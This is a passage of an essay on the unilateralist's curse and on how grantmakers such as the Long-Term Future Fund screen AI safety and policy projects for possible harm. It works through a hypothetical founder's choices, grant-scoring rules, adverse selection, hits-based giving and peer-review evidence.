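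The paper's first remedy is to consult others, which in the model works by averaging out errors. The average of ten independent estimates has a typical error of about 0.3 instead of 1, and the chance that it is positive for a project worth −1 is less than one in a thousand. The advice is to give more weight to people with a good record on similar questions and to anyone who is confident that the harm would be large. The founder should also keep her own impression separate from the view she reaches after hearing everyone else, and act on that second view when the stakes are high. She can follow her own wilder ideas in small tests and private discussion.

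The engineer should also find out why more experienced people haven't already tried her approach. Bostrom and colleagues noted that people who once judged an idea to be bad never develop the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those currently able to act leaves out many of its opponents. If she asks only people who are also thinking of starting policy groups, her sample will be unusually enthusiastic.

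The rule about a significant minority is stricter than a majority vote, and stricter than another passage in the same article, which says the curse lifts if people hold back when "most" of their field would disagree. If a significant minority means three people out of ten, and anyone who puts the value below zero counts as an objector, the rule would stop a good project 20% of the time, as in the table. But the rule counts only people who expect significant harm. If that means an estimate below −1, at least three of the ten would object to the good project only about 0.1% of the time, and to the project worth −1 95% of the time. The rule is therefore safe to follow mainly because it distinguishes useless projects from harmful ones.

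This distinction is easy to lose in practice. An adviser who says "I wouldn't do this" may mean either thing, and the engineer heard only secondhand that a reader of her application expected harm. If she gave up whenever at least one of ten advisers expected serious harm, she would drop a good project 21% of the time. MacAskill's complaint about single objectors is about this habit, which the rule does not recommend.

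A stricter threshold than a majority makes sense when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. In the table, the two are the same size (+1 and −1). If the harmful version of a policy campaign would set the field back ten times as much as the good version would advance it, it is reasonable to lose some good campaigns in order to stop nearly all the bad ones.

Experience makes each person's errors smaller. If a few years in the field halved the standard deviation, the chance that a single person would misjudge the −1 project as good would drop from 16% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of ten would do so would drop from 82% to 21%. Experience also improves the project and supplies the advisers whom the other rules require. However, work goes undone while people gain that experience. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who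 could help couldn't spend a year training first. It suggests that anyone who can't find training or a network stick to safer problems. It presents one to three years as a general judgment and cites no data for it.

### How well a new AI safety group fits

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. Institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs under all three. That is a reason for caution in building AI or publishing dangerous findings about it, but a small group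 that wants to brief legislative staff only partly fits the argument's premises.

Founders, advisers and funders in AI safety mostly want the same thing. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* thought this made the curse more relevant to effective altruism than to most of history, since people joined the movement because they agreed about the common good. But an adviser at an established organization may also be competing with the newcomer for staff and money. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas warned that the principle of conformity could strengthen already powerful groups by helping them coordinate. They dropped that passage from the published version.

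The engineer cannot act alone, because she needs staff and money. Suppose ten people could have had her idea and its true value is −1. If anyone who likes it must also persuade one funder who judges independently, the chance that the group gets started falls from 82% to 13%. With five such funders, any of whom can pay, the chance rises to 48%. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* also noted that spreading grantmaking among more people could increase the risk that harmful projects get funded. The curse is strongest for steps that need nobody's permission, like emailing a legislator's office or talking to a reporter.

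She can also close the group. If she starts with a handful of meetings and asks afterward how they went, she can stop before much has happened. But she can't undo a bad first impression on the staff she met, or take back anything sensitive she told them.

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that a project's value is the same whoever carries it out, and this is the premise that fits career and funding decisions worst. It holds for leaking a formula, but a policy group is worth much more with a tactful, well-informed founder than with a careless one. An adviser may therefore like the idea and still think the would-be founder is the wrong person for it. She needs an opinion about her own work, which advisers can give only if they have seen some of it.

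The independence of people's judgments is also doubtful, because AI safety is a small field whose members read the same posts, work at the same few organizations and ask one another for opinions. Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their view of some topic from a single guru. Whatever the guru favors appears to have majority support, even though only one person has thought about it.

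When people share the same errors, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but consulting others also helps less. If half the variance in five people's errors comes from a common source, the chance that at least one of them launches the −1 project falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. The years of training could increase these shared errors if everyone spends them at the same two or three organizations. The engineer would learn more from four advisers who formed their opinions separately than from ten who had discussed the plan together, and she can ask each of them how they formed their view.

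### Projects that most people think are useless

When the Centre for Effective Altruism was promoting the new EA Funds in 2017, a commenter on its post *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* defended centralized funding as a protection against the curse, since a bad project can get money more easily when there are many funders to ask. Another replied that the curse applies only when, say, 99% of people think a project is harmful and would want to veto it, not when 99% think it useless and 1% think it useful. On that view, preventing harm would require at most a shared veto, not centralized control of funding.

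The model supports this objection as far as harm goes. Suppose nine people independently estimate the value of the engineer's group at zero and she estimates it at +2. The average of all ten estimates is +0.2. An average that high would be extremely unlikely if the true value were −1, so she is risking little beyond her own time and her backers' money.

The best reply in the discussion was that optimism also picks out useless projects. Suppose everybody knows that one charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, while a hundred others do 0.1 units but are hard to evaluate. Each donor will probably overrate at least one of the hundred and give to it, whereas donors who pooled what they knew would all choose the first charity. A critic answered that this is not the curse, only the usual overrating of a top-ranked option. He was right about the name, but the donors still do less good than they could.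 Similarly, if the engineer's current job is worth +0.5 and her group +0.2, she does less good by leaving. That is a reason for her to think again and for a funder to prefer other applicants, but not for anyone to stop her if she finds the money elsewhere.

The objection also assumes that people who call a plan harmless have looked for harm. Many will have thought about it for only two minutes and found it unexciting. One adviser in ten might know that a sympathetic legislator is about to introduce a bill and that another group has asked everyone to keep quiet until then. Her warning should outweigh the indifference of the other nine, because she knows something they don't. The engineer will hear that warning only if she asks her advisers what the plan could damage as well as whether they like it.

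## How grantmakers screen projects for possible harm

When the engineer applies for a grant, grantmakers have to work out what harm her plan could do, whether or not she has asked anyone herself. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published a good deal about how it assessed possible harm. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. Its managers planned to give away its remaining money late that year, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Some of those managers still make grants through the ARM Fund, which uses almost the same procedure.

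### From first reading to payment

According to a manager at EA Funds' animal welfare fund, the LTFF rejected about 40% of applications at a first reading because they were out of scope or clearly too weak, such as a request to support a local recycling charity. Possible harm played little part in these early rejections.

Each remaining application went to a "principal investigator", a fund manager who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. The investigator often interviewed the applicant, and could also read earlier work, call references or consult an outside expert. Much of the screening for harm happened at this stage, and much of it concerned the applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, lists what counted against a borderline applicant: deceit, a habit of acting rashly without consulting others, and rumors too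 minor for the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Health team to investigate.

Investigators also asked other funders. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, thought Open Philanthropy was good at avoiding reputational harm, and so spent less time checking for it when Open Philanthropy had already funded a project. The fund was therefore unlikely to catch a danger that Open Philanthropy had missed.

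The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. Usually two or three people scored each application. The fund approved a grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.5 for most of the year before August 2023. Suppose two people gave the engineer +4. She would get the money if the third thought her group useless and gave it 0, for an average of 2.67, but not if the third thought it slightly harmful and gave it −1, for an average of 2.33. A −5 would prevent approval of any application with three scores, since even two +5s would bring the average only to 1.67.

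In practice the managers could discuss a case and change their minds. Zhang said they often disagreed about how to weigh a project's upside against its downside when both were large. But they were short of time. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, and Oliver Habryka, another manager, put its staff at about one and a half full-time equivalents. That is roughly three hours per application. Habryka said that during the busiest months most grants got an evaluation from just one manager and a quick check from the chair. Larger grants, and those with more potential for harm, tended to get more readers.

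Legal and administrative checks come last. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then housed the Long-Term Future Fund, checked whether each grant fitted its charitable purposes, according to the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). At the ARM Fund, specialists check matters such as charity law after the vote, and almost every approved grant passes. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, checks an organization's governance and registration and asks about upcoming changes.

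These checks mainly protect the charity that pays the grant, and would not reveal that a founder is likely to annoy legislators. The same legal and reputational worries also affected earlier decisions. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) admitted to gradually limiting what to consider because of the risk to the Centre. Grants to individuals and companies, and for work close to policy, caused much of the trouble. Zhang had said in 2023 that the fund might not be legally allowed to pay for attempts to influence legislation. So the LTFF might have turned the engineer down, or never seriously considered her, for a reason unrelated to whether her group would do good.

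### Which harms count

The ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of a large downside, so a small risk of a small harm does not disqualify a project. It specifically names work that speeds up AI progress, which leaves less time to make AI safe, and "safety-washing", which gives a dangerous system an undeserved reputation for safety. The fund also avoids funding people who might commit academic fraud or make the field hostile to open inquiry.

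Zhang was wary of projects in areas where several groups would get in each other's way, such as lobbying the Californian government for one particular reporting rule. Zhang also disliked names that suggest a group covers a whole field. A career adviser called "Longtermist Career Consulting" would discourage competitors more than one called "80,000 Hours". The engineer can easily address this objection by giving her group a modest name.

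EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which is meant to be fast and tolerant of failure. In the launch announcement, EA Funds says that most grants will achieve little and that occasional big successes should make up for the rest. It also promises quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why, but the announcement includes no separate test for harm.

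### Harm and poor value in a set of real cases

In August 2023 Zhang posted nine anonymized examples of adverse selection, mostly from the LTFF's files, with some details changed and some cases merged. Eight describe particular kinds of application. Zhang didn't label them by type of concern, but most are easy to sort.

| Application | What the fund learned | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Promising safety research in an unfamiliar specialty | An outside scientist said the supposedly new idea was common in that specialty | Value |
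| A fresh academic perspective on AI safety | An outside academic thought the applicant's publications lacked rigor | Value |
| A new plan from a past grantee | The last grant had produced no results and no explanation | Value |
| A new plan from another past grantee | The last grant had produced mediocre results | Value |
| A plan with endorsements and many buzzwords | The managers couldn't tell it apart from ordinary work on making AI more capable | Value or harm |
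| A project in a sensitive field | Another funder had serious doubts about the leader's competence | Harm |
| A promising plan from someone with a bad reputation | Zhang looked into the rumors and found serious problems of character or integrity | Harm |
| A plan from someone with minor warning signs | Another funder had already paid, apparently without the same checks | Harm, though the worry later proved unfounded |

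Harm was clearly the concern in three of Zhang's eight examples, but Zhang had picked them partly for their relevance to downside risks. Zhang wrote that the LTFF and other funders rejected projects mainly because the expected results did not justify the cost. Mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason on the list.

That sounds milder than Claire Zabel's remark the same year that a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she had seen looked harmful. Both can be right, because if a fifth of them looked harmful, that would be a substantial fraction, and poor value would still explain most rejections. Neither of them published a count.

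In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund described nine fictionalized projects that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They ranged from $6,000 for someone to study the inner workings of language models at weekends to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research. The descriptions cover the applicant's record, the plan and the price, and contain no warnings about harm, as one would expect if value decides most close calls. The examples are little help in estimating how many harmful projects applied, because those would have scored far below the funding threshold.

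The difference between the two grounds matters to an applicant because only rejection for low value depends on the funder's budget. The LTFF's threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, and the fund raised it from 2.5 to 2.9 when money ran short in 2023. The same project, with an average score of 2.7, would have passed in early 2022 and failed in August 2023. But the fund said it would never support a project that it believed to be harmful on balance, however much money it raised. If the engineer's application failed on value, she can ask for less money or reapply when the fund has more money, but if it failed because of harm, she has to change the plan or show that the fear is mistaken.

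### When mediocre work counts as harm

Mediocre work is the hardest to classify as either harmful or just poor value. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested that the LTFF could fund anyone above a certain talent level and worry less about the project. A fund manager disagreed, arguing that much of a grant's effect is on the surrounding field, and that low-quality work dilutes a field and attracts more work like it.

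The commenter replied that experts are bad at recognizing quality. Academic reviewers judge finished papers, with more time and more senior people than the LTFF had, yet they rejected early versions of work that later won Nobel Prizes. The commenter argued that a fund that also tries to guess what outsiders will think of a paper is likely to conform to prevailing opinion and reject the mavericks who make breakthroughs. The commenter also thought that bad work is mostly forgotten, and that a paper that inspires a lot of further research probably wasn't bad.

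The manager answered that this may be true of established fields, but AI safety was very new, and amateurish work might put off talented people, as 80,000 Hours also warned. The manager gave the example of cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which mainstream scientists regard with great skepticism. The manager doubted that most of the weak work the LTFF could fund would do that much damage, but expected it to affect who joined the field. The LTFF had also chosen managers with different views, and gave extra weight to a project if one of them was very excited about it.

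The commenter's point about citations is weak, because people can cite a paper to criticize it, and researchers can spend years working on a fashionable mistake. But the manager's argument works only if outsiders notice the mediocre work. That is plausible for the only paper on a subject but unlikely for a weekend project.

In practice, the LTFF seems to have treated most mediocre research as a poor use of money rather than as harmful. If dilution were a serious harm, mediocre research would be worse than nothing, and the fund should have refused to pay for it at any budget. But according to its own list of representative grants, with $10 million to spend in six months it might have paid $2,000 for a student to present a paper at a prestigious conference, even though the managers did not think the research was particularly valuable. With $7.5 million, it might have given a second grant to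 someone whose first had produced little.

### Looking for the facts that decide the question

Habryka argued that people usually have some model of how a project will work, and that whether the model predicts a good or bad result depends on a few facts they are unsure of. He thought the evaluator's main job was to identify those facts, and that evaluators should spend less effort on classifying projects as good or bad.

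In the 2023 question-and-answer session, for example, someone urged the LTFF to fund campaigns for a global moratorium on building more advanced AI. Lawrence Chan, a new fund manager, strongly agreed that such work was important. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, was unsure whether it would do good or harm, partly because of "overhangs". If computing power keeps accumulating during a pause, AI might advance in a sudden jump when the pause ends. If the two voted +3 and −1, they would learn less from the average than from asking how likely such a jump is and whether a moratorium could be designed to prevent it.

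In the engineer's case, suppose there is a 30% chance that another group is already working quietly with the same legislators. Her group would then interfere with that work and be worth −10; otherwise it would be worth +10. Its expected value is 7 − 3 = +4, the same as in her original table. A funder who first calls to check can fund her group only if no other group is already at work, which raises the expected value to +7.

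Sometimes there is no such phone call to make, or the project is too small to justify one. A grantmaker at the LTFF advised newcomers not to agonize over most borderline applications, because these would have little effect either way. A long investigation is worthwhile when a project could be very good or very bad and more research is likely to show which.

### Projects that other funders have refused

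Applicants rejected by one funder can try another, which exposes the second funder to what economists call adverse selection. Strong projects get money quickly and stop looking for it, so the projects still looking are more likely to be ones that another funder has already examined and refused, perhaps for reasons the second funder can't see.

Suppose 200 projects apply to one fund, half of them worth +1 and half worth −1, and the fund makes the same random errors as the people in the earlier model. It accepts 84 of the good projects and 16 of the harmful ones. The 100 it rejected then apply to a second fund, which is just as accurate but doesn't know they were rejected. The second fund accepts about 13 of the 16 good projects and about 13 of the 84 harmful ones, so half of its grants do harm, compared with 16% of the first fund's.

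*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) describes adverse selection as a form of the winner's curse. Adverse selection therefore resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the unilateralist's curse can arise even if everyone has the same information and merely makes different errors. Adverse selection is worst when earlier funders know something that later ones don't, and it can leave funders with useless projects as readily as harmful ones.

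A funder who knows that another fund has rejected a project can be stricter. If the second fund accepted only projects that it estimated at above 0.8, it would fund about 9 good ones and 3 harmful ones. It would do even better if it asked the first fund why it rejected them. Stein-Perlman also recommended this, but warned that the answer may depend on secrets or take too long to explain. Stein-Perlman thought a busy grantmaker should sometimes bet on a promising project after little investigation if only money is at risk, but should be careful if the project could do serious damage.

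Private donors don't always ask whether another funder has already rejected a project. Zhang gives the example of several donors who told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

Even so, some unfunded projects have never been rejected. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. She said Open Philanthropy's staff were so short of time that people shouldn't conclude much from its not having funded a project. Zhang also warned against assuming the worst about rejected projects, because earlier funders may have had bad reasons or different priorities, and funders who coordinate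 closely may all make the same mistake. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund replied that he wouldn't put much effort into the problem.

Since 2026 some funders have reduced the problem by looking at the same applications together. The LTFF passed most of its applications, where it had permission, to Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started. Evaluators there rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. If several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost. The system, called the S-Process, comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In that fund's main 2026 round, evaluators on every track can assess all applications guaranteed to be eligible, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. With a common pool, fewer projects reach a funder who doesn't know that others have rejected them. But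 one funder who follows an overoptimistic evaluator can still fund a harmful project.

### Rejections without reasons

Zhang thought it was often unwise or unethical for funders to warn one another by publishing their reasons for rejecting a project. The reasons may rest on private information. Writing them up takes time and can look like "punching down" at people with less power. Other funders might treat a subjective judgment as settled and copy it. Fewer people would apply if a rejection could end in public criticism.

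Most of these objections are to publication, and apply much less to privately telling an applicant that harm was the concern. Yet the LTFF rarely gave rejected applicants any feedback. At one point, requests for feedback had overwhelmed its managers. One manager also argued that changing someone's plans takes several conversations, and that people may give a funder's hasty comment too much weight.

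Confidentiality can also be an obstacle. A job advertisement from the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) describes an imaginary day for its chair, who takes a call from a whistleblower about a grantee's management and academic integrity. The chair may share the notes within the fund and with the Community Health team, but has to ask before telling anyone else. If the grantee applied again, the fund could hardly explain its doubts without revealing who called.

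The fund's silence about its reasons harms applicants because they need different advice depending on why they were turned down. When someone asked what the LTFF would like to tell rejected applicants, Zhang said the fund made many mistakes, and that anyone still excited about a project should pursue it in their spare time or look for money elsewhere. This is good advice for someone whose project was slightly too expensive, but it is close to the opposite of what the fund believes about a project that looked dangerous. The engineer has heard only a rumor and can't tell which kind of applicant she is. If the reviewer thought her group would get in the way of another one, a sentence saying so would have let her call that group or explain that the reviewer was wrong. Without it, she may abandon a good plan or take a harmful one to the next funder.

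A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* proposed that funders openly tell applicants when they reject a project because of its possible harm. The commenter's draft email thanks the applicant, warns that the project may carry great risks, and offers a call with a specialist who can explain them and suggest ways to reduce them. It also suggests career coaching at 80,000 Hours, with the funder as a reference, and says that this is not an unusual reason for a rejection. Funders would send it mainly to people who seemed likely to carry on anyway. The commenter called simply refusing the money and hoping the project disappears "a terrible strategy", because a determined founder can often find a rich donor outside the movement.

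Another commenter strongly agreed and said a colleague was already doing similar work with the Community Health team. But as far as the commenter knew, the team was not very open about why it was contacting people, and well-meaning founders struggle to interpret vague signals. The commenter thought the main obstacle was a lack of qualified people to make the calls.

The email would suit someone like the engineer, if the worry is about her plan and she can address it. It is harder to send when the concern comes from a confidential complaint about the applicant. Even then, a funder could often say that it was worried about harm without saying who raised the concern, and the applicant would at least know that asking for less money won't help.

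## Hits-based giving against screening for harm

Any screen for harm will sometimes turn away a project that would have succeeded. That is a serious loss if a few successes do most of the good, as Holden Karnofsky thought they do in philanthropy (*Hits-based giving*, 2016). At the time, every grant Open Philanthropy recommended needed approval from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, so the essay was also a statement of policy.

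### Why a funder might accept nine failures in ten

Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally promising. He was willing to accept a chance of failure above 90% if the expected value was high enough, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail.

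Karnofsky supported hits-based giving partly with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors backed long-term projects whose success they had no way of predicting, and profoundly changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky argued that one such success could make up for many failures. He admitted that successes may be easier to remember than failures, but said he had drawn his examples from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists.

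He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks, because they need neither a profit nor wide public approval. Venture capitalists already take similar risks, and a few enormous winners pay for their many losing investments.

Karnofsky then listed safeguards that suit most decisions but not, in his view, this kind of giving. Open Philanthropy would not:

- require strong evidence before funding something
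- look for a high probability of success
- defer to experts or conventional wisdom, though it would worry if no expert at all agreed
- go to great lengths to avoid controversy
- expect to justify its grants fully in writing
- put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles
- avoid looking overconfident and underinformed, even at some risk of really being so.

He judged each safeguard by whether it would get in the way of the best grants imaginable. This test leaves out the harm a safeguard would prevent, so a rule that would have prevented one Green Revolution and ten disasters fails it.

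Karnofsky also wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many is unlikely to be extraordinarily good. He preferred that individuals pursue ideas that excite them rather than reach consensus first. 80,000 Hours gives people in fragile fields nearly the opposite advice in its rule about a significant minority. Consensus tends to eliminate both good and bad unusual projects, so its value depends on how much harm the bad ones would do.

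### What Karnofsky said about harm

Karnofsky dealt with harm mostly in one short passage. He said a funder should ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. The greater the possible damage, the more cautious the funder should be, and the more work it should put into finding counterarguments before going ahead. He also ruled out deception, coercion and other breaches of ordinary ethics, because people convinced of their own unusual ideas had done a great deal of harm that way.

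So he did not reject screening for harm, but his arithmetic omits the possibility of harm. In his example, the bad outcome is that the grant prevents no deaths, though it might also cause some. At a research event held by Open Philanthropy (2017), he again described failed bets as grants that have no impact.

He also said that he chose his historical examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was positive. The same patience and tolerance of failure made the conservative legal movement's achievements possible, and someone who dislikes those achievements would count them as a very large harm.

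Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the essay, replaces the example of the legal movement with the polio vaccine. It now says that nearly all ambitious grants have some chance of a negative outcome, such as a badly run advocacy campaign that might set back the policy it supports. Coefficient Giving looks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable", without saying how bad that can be. The disappointments it names all achieved too little, such as malaria research that has not yet saved lives and advocacy for pandemic preparedness that won little of the funding it sought. Coefficient Giving also looks for people with a strong track record, which the engineer does not yet have.

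### Anti-unicorns

Kulveit argued in 2019 that the comparison with startups fails for projects aimed at the long-term future. Investors look for "unicorns", startups worth over a billion dollars, and don't have to worry about "anti-unicorns", whose harm is equally outsized, because a failed startup usually can't be worth much less than zero. People who fund work on the long-term future do have to worry about projects that cause harm on that scale.

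A commenter replied that ordinary startups can also harm society, by injuring customers or bystanders or by drawing people and investment away from better projects. This is true, but investors in a limited company can lose only what they put in, however much harm the company does. A philanthropist is supposed to care about everyone a project affects, so no such limit applies to her, whatever cause she funds. Kulveit's argument matters most for the long-term future because the possible harm there is so large.

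Kulveit also thought the most harmful projects could be ones that succeed in a narrow sense. They have competent teams, produce results and change the world in a way that isn't obviously wrong. Funders therefore can't just try many things, or just check whether a team can carry out its plan.

Competence can make a bad project worse because a project's effect is often the product of several factors. Kokotajlo and Oprea used this to explain why a few projects have enormous effects in *Counterproductive altruism*. For the engineer's group, the factors might be how many legislative staff she briefs, how far she changes their minds, and how much good the resulting law does. If the law does harm, the last factor is negative, and the more staff she briefs and persuades, the more damage she causes. Kokotajlo and Oprea also concluded that a type of project can be harmful on balance even if almost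 every example of it is good.

Besides the case of persuading a regulator to certify AI systems as safe too early, Kulveit gave four more hypothetical examples of such harm:

- bad outreach that creates a highly distorted version of effective altruism in a major country
- coordinating the movement in a way that increases tension and possibly splits it
- publishing research that is an information hazard
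- giving bad strategic advice to important people in AI or AI safety.

The regulator example fits the claim about competent teams, because only an able group could persuade a regulator, and the group's success would create the false sense of security. Bad outreach and bad advice result from ordinary incompetence, though with larger consequences, so a funder who checked the team's ability might catch them.

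Real examples are hard to agree on. In the EA Forum discussion of *Counterproductive altruism*, one commenter suggested that the top two or three AI companies all grew out of AI safety. Another replied that without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the same people might all be working at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. If the first commenter is right, these companies could be anti-unicorns of the kind Kulveit described, because they are extremely competent, but if the second is right, they may have done good. Since people still disagree about such well-known companies, a grantmaker with three hours per application could hardly have settled the question in advance.

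### Two possible distributions

In his reply to Linch Zhang's post on adverse selection, Austin Chen of Manifund asked whether funding work on the long-term future is more like admitting a class to Harvard, where average quality matters, or like investing in very young startups. A startup investor mainly needs to avoid missing the one Facebook, and can tolerate 99 failures. Chen thought the startup comparison was closer. Someone objected that an investor's losses are limited and a grantmaker's are not. Chen agreed, but said the importance of this difference depends on how large and how common the best and worst outcomes are. He illustrated this with made-up numbers for two sets of 100 projects.

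| | Successes | Harmful projects | Projects with no effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | 95 | +600 |
| Severe harm | 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | 95 | −1,000 |

A funder can pay for everything and still do a lot of good in the mild case, but careful filtering matters much more in the severe one. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best don't necessarily look good at first. Manifold, the prediction market company he used as his example, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for its early grants. ACX Grants funded it, but the startup program Y Combinator and an effective altruist program in the Bahamas turned it down.

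Chen also noted that extra screening reduces the number of harmful projects but discourages some good ones. Suppose a screen stops a share *d* of the total harm and loses a share *f* of the total success. It does better than funding everything if

*d* × total harm > *f* × total success.

The ratio *f*/*d* must be less than total harm divided by total success, which is 400/1,000 = 0.4 in the mild case and 3,000/2,000 = 1.5 in the severe case.

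A screen that stops half the harm and loses a tenth of the success has an *f*/*d* of 0.2, so it helps in both cases. The total rises from +600 to +700 in the mild case and from −1,000 to +300 in the severe case. If the screen loses 30% of the success instead, *f*/*d* is 0.6. The mild total falls from +600 to +500, while the severe total improves from −1,000 to −100, which is still worse than funding nothing.

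Rejecting applications at random gives an *f*/*d* of 1, because it stops harm and loses success in the same proportion. Even random rejection helps in the severe case, where the average project is harmful. In the mild case, a screen helps only if the share of harm it stops is more than two and a half times the share of success it loses.

A funder who doesn't know which case is real should average them. If she thinks the mild case is 80% likely, the expected total success is 1,200 and the expected total harm is 920, so the threshold is about 0.77, nearly twice as high as if she were sure of the mild case. The severe case affects the average a lot, even though she thinks it unlikely, because much more is at stake in it. So screening may be worthwhile even if Chen is probably right.

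### Founders who never apply

A funder can't measure all of *f* from its own records, because some founders are put off before they apply. Suppose warnings about harm deter 20% of founders, good and bad alike, and the funder then uses the first screen on the rest. Then 80% × 90% = 72% of the original success remains, so *f* is 28%, although the funder would estimate it at 10%. The share of harm prevented also rises, from 50% to 60%.

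In the mild case, *f*/*d* is now about 0.47, which is above the threshold. The total is +560, compared with +700 for the screen alone and +600 for funding everything with no warnings. If careful founders are more likely than reckless ones to heed the warnings, as 80,000 Hours feared, the total is even lower.

### What is known about the inputs

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety. Chen's numbers were illustrations, and both of his sets contain three or four harmful projects in a hundred. Claire Zabel's remark about rejected applications suggests a higher share, but she didn't say how harmful the bad ones looked, and many small expected harms could add up to less than one severe harm.

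Funders could learn something about *f* by following up on the projects they rejected, since some get funding elsewhere. Estimating *d* is harder, because no one can observe whether a project that never started would have done harm.

The value of *d* also depends on what the screen checks. If Kulveit is right that the worst projects may be well run, calling references and reading past work will stop few of them. The same checks will still turn away good founders with short track records. To catch a competent but harmful project, a grantmaker has to ask whether the plan would be good for the world if it worked.

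### How well reviewers predict results in science

The closest evidence comes from science funding, where researchers can compare reviewers' scores with what the grants later produced. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even among applicants with similar records and institutions. Another economist, Lars Lefgren, concluded in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

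Li and Agha found that reviewers were better at recognizing likely hits than at excluding weak work. Their scores were especially good at predicting which grants would produce the most-cited papers, but weren't clearly related to the number of papers in the bottom fifth. NIH officials occasionally funded an application despite a very poor score. These exceptions, about 1% of the sample, did better than their scores suggested, which mildly supports Karnofsky's wish to let one well-informed person decide.

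Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. They ranked a grant from the more-cited half above one from the less-cited half 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and let a lottery choose among them.

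Both results may be right. A later review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, suggested that panels can recognize the top 2% and the weak applications but not rank those in between. It added that the panels' apparent success with the top 2% may reflect fame, since famous scientists attract both good scores and citations. A smaller study of a different review system, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, also found that applications with better scores did better on average, though results varied widely.

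Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, doubted that funded grants can fairly test how well review scores predict results. The data leave out rejected applications, and the few poorly rated ones that get funded are not typical. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so a reviewer who correctly spots a flaw may later appear to have been wrong.

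Fang and colleagues' figures give a rough illustration of the formula. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of the grants they studied, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding. The NIH would therefore have rejected 42% of the more-cited half and 58% of the less-cited half, for an *f*/*d* of about 0.72. A screen for harm with the same accuracy would do more harm than good in Chen's mild case but would help in the severe case.

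However, screening for harm may be easier than ranking good applications. Fang and colleagues accepted that reviewers can generally tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, and a grantmaker who discovers that an applicant faked data doesn't need to make a fine distinction. Judging whether a competent policy campaign will turn out badly is probably harder than either. The NIH studies offer little help with that because none of them measured harm, and citation counts can't go below zero to reflect it.

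### What tolerance of failure did for hits and flops

In 1980, NIH reviewers told Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application, a plan to alter specific genes in mammalian cells. They thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and succeeded. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed.

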